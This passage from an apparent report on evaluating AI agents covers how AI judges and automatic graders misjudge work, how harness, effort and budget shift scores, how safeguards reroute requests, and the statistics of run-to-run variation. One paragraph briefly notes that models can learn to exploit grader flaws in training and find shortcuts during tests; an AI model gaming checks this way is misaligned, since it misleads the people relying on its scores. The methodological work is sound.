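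At worst, the judge rejected every good project from the older models, and all its acceptances were mistakes. Even then, it would have accepted only 3.1% of the bad work. Under this assumption for the older models and the most favourable one for the newer models, the judge's false acceptance rate still more than tripled from the older models to the newer ones.

The tuning could not have revealed this. Because it matched only the totals, the judge could have accepted the right 3% of projects or an entirely wrong 3%, and the result would have looked the same. Nor would a correction have helped. Solving the formula for the true rate gives:

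*t* = (observed rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

For any values of *a* and *b* that fit the older models, as long as the judge passes good work more often than bad, GPT-5.5's observed 17.9% becomes a "corrected" rate of about 20% or more, even further from the 6.25% that people found. When the Center tried other reasonable thresholds, the judge still overstated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of about 3 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.5.

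A likely reason is that newer models produce bad work that looks better, such as the Center's example of a bathroom picture generated by GPT-5.5. Older models probably failed more often in ways that were visible at a glance. This explanation fits the numbers, but the Center illustrates it with one project and doesn't say how many false acceptances involved such fakes.

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. If *a* and *b* are the same for every model, and the grader accepts good work more often than bad, a model with a higher true rate always gets a higher observed rate. Here *b* varied, but it was higher for the two better models, so the error raised the observed rates of models that belonged higher in the ranking anyway.

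A judge's errors can make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one. Suppose one model completes 5% of projects, but its failures are hard to spot, so the judge accepts 15% of its bad work. A second model completes 10%, and its failures are easier to spot, so the judge accepts only 5% of its bad work. If the judge accepts 80% of good work from both, the weaker model scores about 18% and the stronger one 12.5%.

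The judge would also have exaggerated the jump between generations. By its verdicts, the rate rose about sixfold, from 3% for the older models to 18.8% for Opus 4.8, while by human evaluators' verdicts it rose two and a half times. Both measurements used the same judge, but using the same grader does not make two scores comparable if the work it grades has changed.

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, according to the Center for AI Safety, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. The experts also disagreed among themselves, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators, with only about 20 minutes per project, may also miss some well-made fakes.

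Sun and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using AI judges only where a program can't do the check. They sent back any task that could only be graded by asking a model whether the result looked right. Where they still needed a model, for a video clip or a rendered scene, they asked it narrow yes-or-no questions about things it could see and had a program add up the answers. This makes a polished appearance less likely to influence the grade, but it excludes work that can't be reduced to such questions. Their example of an unsuitable request is "Design an RPG game with monsters", which a freelancer might well receive.

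### Tests and other automatic checks

A program that runs tests costs little to run and applies the same rule each time, and an attractive picture doesn't affect its result. But it checks only what its makers thought to test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied how often this kind of checking goes wrong in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks, wrote a checklist based on known problems and their own experience, and applied it to ten of them. Where the checklist pointed to a flaw, they ran experiments to confirm it and measure its effect.

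They looked for two conditions. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success exactly when the agent has succeeded, which in the formula is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task exactly when it has the ability that the task should measure, so there are no shortcuts and no impossible tasks. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. Some of the effects were large:

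| Benchmark | Kind of work | Effect of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Airline customer service | An agent that returned empty answers scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Fast code for graphics chips | Scores were 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Scores were 5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | Wrong patches could pass on 5.2% of tasks |

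Some customers in τ-bench ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, so the grader wrongly counted this as a success. The do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Submitting nothing is a useful test of any grader. An idle agent's true completion rate is zero, so the formula reduces to observed rate = *b*, and the score is the share of empty submissions that the grader accepts. The score doesn't measure how often the grader accepts more convincing bad work, as the example of the AI judge shows. To check for the opposite error, benchmark makers can submit a correct solution and see whether the grader accepts it. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver for this, since it also proves that the task is possible.

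People had checked the unit tests in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but some tests still missed unusual cases, so a patch could pass without properly fixing the fault. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found this on 5.2% of the tasks, which was enough to make 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong. The AI judge had much larger errors but got the order nearly right, probably because the models it compared had scores that were far apart. The leading coding agents' scores were so close that a few wrong verdicts could swap their places.

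Automatic graders also reject good work. A program that compares text may reject a correct answer because it contains an extra word or is worded differently. In one analysis cited by Zhu and colleagues, unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. The test environment can also cause failures. In WebArena, limits on how often agents could contact the websites stopped some agents from completing their tasks. As agents improve, such flaws account for a larger share of the gap between their scores and 100%.

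Even a complete set of tests covers only part of what an employer wants. A patch can pass every test and still be hard to read or duplicate code elsewhere in the program, and the software's maintainers may reasonably reject it. The percentage of an agent's patches that pass the tests is therefore not a measure of how many a professional would accept.

Flaws matter more when an agent finds them. Developers also use automatic graders in training, which rewards a model for whatever the grader accepts, including work that passes the check without serving its purpose. Agents can also find such shortcuts during a test. Under the checklist, makers should therefore keep reference answers out of the agent's reach, clear leftover data between tasks, and investigate odd results, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks.

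Repairing a benchmark can lower scores considerably. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with complicated grading, they reduced overestimation by 33 percentage points. If an older agent was tested before the repair and a newer one after it, the newer agent could score lower even though it is better.

The ten assessments date from 2025, and makers may have repaired some of these benchmarks since. Newer reviews still find problems. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had begun an initiative to audit benchmarks. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch did not have enough information to judge another four benchmarks.

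## The system being tested: model, harness, time and money

Leaderboards usually list scores under the names of models, although each score belongs to a model together with its harness, settings and budget. Kotlin (2026), the website of a programming language, has a leaderboard of coding agents that names the harness as well as the model. The top row in November 2026 is Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, which completed 75.3% of the tasks for $0.84 each. Opus 5.5 is also in fifth place, with 69.7% for $0.35 a task, but that row can't be listed under one model's name because its harness, Junie, also uses a cheap OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna.

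### What the harness controls

Whoever sets up the harness decides what the model can see and do, how much it remembers and when it has to stop. They also choose the reasoning effort, a setting with levels such as low, high and max that controls how much text the model writes for itself before it acts. Each of these choices can move the completion rate either way:

| Choice | How it can raise the rate | How it can lower the rate |
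|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can run code or open a file in the right program | The agent wastes steps on tools it uses badly |
| Screen access | The agent can use programs that have no text commands, and can see how its work looks | Clicking through menus is slower than typing commands and leaves more room for error |
| Memory | The agent keeps what it learned earlier in the run | Old messages drop out, or a summary loses a detail the agent needs |
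| Retries | A lost connection doesn't end the run | Repeated attempts use up the budget |
| Self-checking | The agent notices a missing file before it submits | A needless revision spoils good work |
| Time limit | A long limit lets a slow model finish | A short limit cuts it off |
| Spending cap | A high cap pays for more attempts and checks | A low cap stops expensive models first |
| Reasoning effort | The model plans better | The model runs out of time or money, or does more than the client asked |

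Retries can also change what a completion rate means. Restarting a run after a lost connection is fair, but restarting it because the grader rejected the work gives the agent a second chance that other agents may not have had.

Limits can affect one model much more than another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models could exploit 20 recent security flaws in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. A footnote attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's original score, but only a little over three times the higher one.

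Equal hours, equal turns and equal dollars favour different models, so it isn't obvious what an equal limit would be. A price cut also changes how much a model can do under a dollar cap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices 20% below those of Fable 5.1, so the same cap now buys 25% more tokens.

The harness also contains written instructions, which can go out of date. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, covers both instructions written for earlier models and turns that end before the work is done. An evaluator who reuses last year's harness unchanged may therefore underrate a new model.

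### The same model with a better memory

The clearest example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. The testers ran the same model on the same games and mainly changed how the harness handled memory. The games don't resemble paid work, and the score isn't a completion rate, because it also depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people.

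According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% at best in September 2026 in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. It scored 99.9% in a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The whole test cost about $19,000 in that harness, compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

OpenAI had found the reason in July, while investigating a low score by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model reasons in private messages before each move. The standard harness deleted these messages after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

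OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the record when it gets too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's results for Astra also show that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
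|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Between low and max effort, Astra gained 45 points in the standard harness and less than one point in the other harness. A likely reason is that a model working out the game again on every move depends on how long it can think each time. Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little, which this doesn't explain.

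### Nineteen models in five harnesses

The harness probably matters less for ordinary work than for a game with many moves, which depends heavily on memory. ShellBench is a better guide to ordinary work. Its 100 tasks resemble errands for a personal assistant, such as choosing a restaurant using emails and saved web pages that contradict each other. A run passes only if it meets every requirement, including the safety ones.

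*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covered 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs, in its first version in November. The December version expanded this to 19 models and 84,600 runs. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, 62.5%.

The gap between the best and worst harness was 8.3 percentage points for a typical model, while the gap between the best and worst model was 47.9 points in a typical harness. The choice of model matters far more than the choice of harness when the models range from the weakest to the strongest. But among the five highest-scoring models, the typical gap was 9.6 points between harnesses and only 7.9 between models. The gap between these models is small partly because the researchers chose them for their high scores, but anyone choosing between the leading models faces the same situation. Some of each gap is also due to chance.

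No harness was much better than the rest overall. Across the 18 models that ran in all five, the harness averages ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%. The combination of model and harness mattered more, as these four models show:

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
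| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 38.1% | 49.4% |

Fable 5.2 scores 7.6 points higher than Astra in Claude Code but 4.3 points lower in Pi. Each model scores 65.3% in its best harness.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model does best in its own maker's harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a study, AgencyBench, that found this for proprietary models. In ShellBench, only two of the eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI got their highest score in their maker's harness: Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Luna in Codex.

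Some of the largest gaps between harnesses may come from runs in which the agent delivered nothing. In Claude Code, 18.9% of the runs by Meta's Muse Wonder Full failed every requirement, compared with almost none in Pi. Koc and colleagues treat failing every requirement as a sign that the agent delivered nothing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon failed this way in more than 13% of its runs in Pi and Claude Code, its two worst harnesses, but in 1.3% or fewer in the others. The data can't show whether the agent, the harness or a technical fault was responsible. Whatever the cause, these runs are weak evidence of how well a model can do the task itself.

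### What more effort and money buy

On ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest effort level than at their lowest. The gains varied enough to change the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra went from 50.5% to 66.4%, the best result of any model at its highest level. Averaged over all three levels, it came fourth with 58.8%, behind the older GPT-6 Astra. Someone who saw only the averages would think that OpenAI's update had made the model worse.

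Gemini 4 Carbon was the exception, losing 4.1 points on average. Most of the loss came from one harness, Pi, where the model's score fell from 61.3% to 46.0%.

More effort also lowered a score on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether code changes are good enough to merge into a real open-source project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at Xhigh effort and lower at Max, the next level up. It cost an average of $6.72 a task at High and $44.70 at Max, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), which took the costs from Anthropic's own report on the models.

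The drop may be due to chance, or the model may have made larger changes than necessary, which maintainers dislike. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of FrontierCode, it told the model to avoid unrelated clean-up, unnecessary complexity and excessive test files.

A model that costs less per token can also cost more per task. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but at Max effort it cost $12.82 a task, nearly twice as much as Fable at High effort, for almost the same score. The harness also affects cost. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 a run on ShellBench in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where it scored slightly lower.

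These costs make the spending cap important. The Center for AI Safety's usual cap of $50 per project would probably have cut off many of Fable 5.2's runs at Max on FrontierCode. Time matters too. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it topped Artificial Analysis's general index. That is too slow for a customer who needs an answer in five minutes.

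Developers don't always report scores at the same effort level, even within one table. Anthropic gives Fable 5.2's score at Xhigh on FrontierCode, at High on the Remote Labor Index and at the highest available level on most other benchmarks. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists the best score from any level. Both companies disclose this, but a reader who copies only the percentages will lose that information.

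### One name, several systems

A developer can also change a system without renaming it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but suspended access on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. When the model returned in July, Mercor retested it on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. The model scored 54.8%, down from 65.5% in June.

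Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* traces almost all of the loss to one part of the benchmark, in which agents diagnose faults from the logs and measurements of running software. The score on that part fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the score on the other part, building software, fell from 61.3% to 59.3%. The score on APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, hardly changed, going from 43.6% to 43.3%.

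Mercor attributes the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier, a program that screens requests for possible misuse. The classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers them. This explanation is plausible because looking for a fault in a system resembles looking for a weakness to attack.

But the classifier would have had to intervene very often to cause a 19-point drop. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on the diagnosis tasks. If substituting Opus for Fable were the only cause of the drop, Opus would have had to do about three-quarters of that work. Switching models mid-task might lower the score further, in which case fewer switches would be enough. A count of the rerouted requests would show whether the classifier intervened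 often enough.

Besides the July release, Anthropic also updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, without changing the model's name. The Decoder reported that the model had performed worse for users trying to build competing AI models, that these users were not told, and that Anthropic later backed away from this measure. Names in comparison tables can also mislead. In OpenAI's launch table, Fable's scores on two benchmarks come from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, as a footnote explains.

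Even before the suspension, evaluators had to decide how to score requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. An invented example illustrates the options.

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks and the safeguards block 20 of them. The new model completes 48 of the other 80, and the older model would complete 6 of the blocked 20.

| Scoring rule | Completion rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count the older model's answers | 54% (54 of 100) | What a customer gets when the older model steps in |
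| Count blocked tasks as failures | 48% (48 of 100) | What a customer gets without a replacement |
| Leave blocked tasks out | 60% (48 of 80) | What the new model does on the tasks it may attempt |

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators used all three rules. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers, which it received on about 8% of its tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores under the first two rules. Fable 5's overall score was nearly the same under both (75.1% and 74.9%), but on a set of graduate-level science questions its score fell from 93.2% to 55.6% and its rank from second to 94th.

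*Agents' Last Exam* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and 22.0% when tasks that Opus 4.8 helped with or took over are included. The tasks involving Opus 4.8 took some work to identify, because Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Excluding them also changes the mix of tasks, since the safeguards that trigger the switch mostly block science and security tasks. A fair comparison therefore has to rescore the other models on the same remaining tasks.

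Fable 5.2 still works this way. In most of Anthropic's applications, Opus 4.8 answers requests that the cybersecurity safeguards flag, and Opus 5 answers those that the biology safeguards flag. Anthropic's published scores for Fable 5.2, including the 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, come from tests with the safeguards on.

### The same harness, or each model's best

Evaluators can run every model in the same harness or each in the one that suits it best. With a shared harness, differences in score come from the models or from chance. The Center for AI Safety uses a uniform setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers a coding benchmark. ARC Prize uses a minimal standard harness for the same purpose, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in its benchmark with an interface that simple.

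But a shared harness can suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them in conditions that ChatGPT and Codex customers never encounter. A result from one harness may also not hold in another, as with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench.

Running each model in its best harness shows what a customer could get today. The chart in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* comes closer to this aim, with models in several harnesses and each model at its best-performing effort level. With this approach, however, a company can come first by tuning its harness well, even if a rival has the better model. Reporting the highest score from many setups also favours whoever tries the most.

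ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. *WildClawBench* runs the same 60 tasks in four harnesses, so readers can make either comparison, as they can with ShellBench.

### Dividing a jump between model and harness

New models often arrive with new harnesses. OpenAI updated Codex when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and the Remote Labor Index's harness has changed between rounds too. To find out how much of a jump comes from the model, evaluators need four scores, as in this invented example:

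| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 10% | 15% |
| **New model** | 20% | 40% |

The headline figure would be a 30-point rise, from 10% to 40%. Changing only the model adds 10 points, and changing only the harness adds 5. The other 15 points appear only when both change, an effect statisticians call an interaction. This could happen if the new harness provides a 3D design program that only the new model can operate well.

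Because of the interaction, the model's share depends on the order of the changes. Changing the model first adds 10 points, and changing the harness then adds 20. In the reverse order, the harness adds 5 points and the model adds 25. Both calculations are correct, so the fairest summary is that the new model contributed between 10 and 25 of the 30 points. This range can't be calculated from the 10% and 40% scores alone.

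OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra compares scores on ARC-AGI-3 that differ in both model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness, and Astra scored 99.9% in a new one, a rise of 92 points. ARC Prize also tested Astra in the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. Changing the model first therefore adds 55 points, and then changing the harness adds 37.

The fourth score, for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same games with the new memory settings, is missing. On the public games, those settings added 25 points and nearly tripled its score. A similar effect here would put the missing score between 22% and 33%. If the harness changed first, the new model would then account for 67 to 77 points of the rise. In either order, the new model accounts for more than half of the rise.

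## Chance: variation between runs and margins of error

An agent's score on a suite can vary between runs even when the model, harness, budget and grader stay the same. The score also depends on which tasks the suite's makers chose, because other equally suitable tasks might have been easier or harder for the agent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between attempts prediction noise and the variation from the choice of tasks data noise. Evaluators can reduce prediction noise by running each task several times, but they can only reduce data noise by adding more tasks.

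### The variance of a completion rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard statistics for this problem. It treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger pool and calculates how much the score would vary across repeated runs, each with a new sample of tasks.

Let *p* be the chance that the agent succeeds at a particular task on any one attempt. For *N* tasks with *K* runs each, the variance of the completion rate *R* is:

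variance of *R* = (variance of *p* across tasks) / *N* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / (*N* × *K*)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in percentage points, like the score.

The first part of the formula is the variation that comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. It is large when the agent finds some tasks easy and others impossible, because the suite may contain too many of one kind. It is zero when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, because swapping one for another would not change its expected score.

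The second part is chance variation between runs of the same task. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and largest, at 0.25, for a task that it passes half the time. Only this part depends on *K*, so only this part shrinks when evaluators repeat the runs.

Two hypothetical agents each take a suite of 100 tasks. Agent A always passes the same 50 tasks and fails the rest, while Agent B has a 50% chance of passing each task.

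| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion rate | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation between runs on the same tasks | 0 points | 5 points |
| Standard deviation with new tasks, one run each | 5 points | 5 points |
| Standard deviation with new tasks, four runs each | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Chance that at least one of five runs succeeds | 50% | 97% |
| Chance that all five runs succeed | 50% | 3% |

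Agent A scores exactly 50% every time it runs this suite, but it might complete 45 or 55 of another 100 tasks from the same pool, so 50% is only a rough estimate of how it would do on other tasks. Agent B's score changes from one run to the next, and averaging four runs halves the uncertainty this causes.

With one run per task, the two parts of the formula always add up to *R*(1 − *R*)/*N*. One run per task is therefore enough to estimate the score's total uncertainty, but not to tell whether the agent is more like A or B.

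Real agents fall in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers repeated runs of an agent called Sonnet on 87 tasks. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. With these numbers, the formula gives the average score a standard deviation of 4.6 points for one run per task and 4.2 points for five. Five times as much computing would thus make the score only slightly more precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 87 tasks.

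### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The last two rows of the table are called pass@5 and pass^5. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, both averaged over the tasks. With one run, both equal the ordinary completion rate, pass@1.

Pass@1 suits work where the client gets one delivery, while pass@k suits work where a person or a program can easily pick out a good result from several attempts, such as code with thorough tests. If the check is unreliable, extra attempts also make it more likely that bad work is accepted. A grader that wrongly accepts 3% of bad work will accept at least one of five bad attempts about 14% of the time.

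Pass^k suits work that an agent does repeatedly without anyone checking it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer service, where an agent should treat the same request correctly every time. The paper's best agent, built on GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been like agent B, with the same chance of success (61%) on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The agent must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

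Evaluators can estimate both measures from the same set of runs. If a task has *n* runs, of which *c* succeed, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose four of five runs succeed. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in six of these pairs, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair has at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%.

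Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured both on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software faults. The table compares two of their agents with Sonnet and with Claude Fable 5.1. Kryukov and Petrov reported the Claude Fable 5.1 results, from 63 runs on 21 programming tasks.

| Agent | Number of runs (*k*) | At least one succeeds | Average | All succeed |
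|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 52.9% | 34.4% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 5 | 76.2% | 63.5% | 49.1% |
| Sonnet | 5 | 27.6% | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 95% | 92% | 86% or 90% |

DeepSWE-preview solved more than half of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but fewer than a sixth of them in all five. Fable 5.1's results varied much less between runs, partly because an agent that passes nearly every task has little room to vary. It was also tested on different tasks and with a different number of runs than the other agents, so the table doesn't show that newer models are more consistent in general.

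How consistently an agent succeeds also depends on the difficulty of the task. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on planning and optimisation problems. In three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once and 7 every time. It solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once but only one every time, so one success on a hard task gives little reason to expect another.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure of consistency separate from the completion rate. They average (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, which gives 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. An agent that fails every task every time also gets 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the completion rate. Their overall reliability score also covers how well agents cope with faults and reworded requests, and whether agents' stated confidence matches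 their results. Across the models they tested, which were released over 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. The study came out in February 2026, before the current leading models.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time, usually choosing each one with some randomness. Each token affects what the model writes next. In an agent, a token can also affect which file the model opens, what it finds there and what it tries afterwards.

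Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of a model on the same programming task. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical, but it then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After writing "Let me search", it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other run it searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

This happened at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness by always choosing the most likely token. Small rounding differences remain because the servers may split up and combine calculations differently each time. Changing the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

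Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 task runs in total. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an evaluator who ran the suite only once could have reported any of the ten.

Scores on individual tasks vary far more between runs than overall scores do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent took 32 tests five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. But its overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, because much of the variation on individual tests cancelled out.

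A score can look more precise than it is when it varies little between runs. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports running three coding agents five times each on 50 sampled issues, with standard deviations of 2.0 to 3.4 points. The steadiest agent solved 54% on average. By the variance formula, a different sample of 50 issues could easily move that score by almost 7 points. The five runs don't measure this variation because they all used the same issues.

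### Infrastructure noise

The computers on which agents run also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same, while the available memory and processing power varied across six settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest limits.

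At the strictest setting, the system stopped any run that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly. Technical failures affected 5.8% of tasks at this setting, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

Fewer technical failures explain only part of the higher score. With up to three times the recommended resources, the success rate changed no more than chance would predict, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points, while technical failures fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let the agent use methods that would not otherwise have worked.

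One task, for example, is to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages and, under a strict memory limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit can therefore determine which AI model looks better.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, but did not measure this. The model's servers probably respond more slowly when busy, which would explain the change.

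Repeating a test on the same machines won't average out the effect of a memory limit, because the limit isn't random. But readers usually don't know what machines each evaluator used, so for them the limit adds uncertainty much as chance does. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the setups are known to match.

Outside evaluators have less control over these conditions than the companies that run the models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. During the project, one hosting company replaced a DeepSeek model with a newer version under the same name. When a provider limited how many requests an agent could make, some agents stopped without reporting the problem, and the software recorded a wrong answer.

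### Margins of error for one score

A confidence interval is a range that shows how much a score could be off by chance. The method used to compute it captures the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. Miller's basic version is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the score. For a completion rate *R* measured with one run on each of *N* tasks, it is the square root of *R*(1 − *R*)/*N*.

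This method works badly when there are very few successes. If an agent completes nothing, it gives a margin of zero, as if nobody could doubt that the true rate was exactly 0%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, avoids this problem. For the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index, it gives these ranges:

| Projects completed | Completion rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5% | about 1% to 5% |
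| 38 | 15.8% | about 12% to 21% |
| 99 | 41.3% | about 35% to 48% |

These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the differences between the three scores. The lowest score, 2.5%, is the least certain relative to its size, because the true value could be less than half or more than twice that. A ratio such as "the rate rose sixteenfold" is therefore much less precise than the rise in percentage points.

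The range can be very wide when a suite is small. In a test by Epoch AI, each model completed none of the 11 tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 0% to 26%. A model that completes one in ten such tasks on average would often fail all 11.

These intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent draws from a larger pool. Related tasks provide less information than independent ones, because an agent that misunderstands one may misunderstand the others. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage made the standard error up to three times as large. APEX-Agents could have a similar problem, since its 480 tasks come from only 33 simulated projects.

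The intervals also account only for chance. If a grader accepts too much bad work, adding thousands of tasks will narrow the interval around a completion rate that is too high.

### Comparing two models task by task

When two models take the same suite, an unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores, so it explains little of the gap between them. Comparing the two overall percentages as if they came from different suites ignores this. Miller instead recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task and calculates the margin of error from those differences.

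Suppose an old model completes 38 of 240 tasks and a new one completes 50, a gain of 5 percentage points. How certain the gain is depends on which tasks they completed:

| | Similar strengths | Different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both models succeed | 35 | 10 |
| Only the old model succeeds | 3 | 28 |
| Only the new model succeeds | 15 | 40 |
| Both models fail | 187 | 162 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 1.6 to 8.4 points | −1.7 to 11.7 points |

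If the models have similar strengths, the new one completes nearly all the tasks the old one did, plus 15 others, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If their strengths differ, each completes many tasks that the other fails, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

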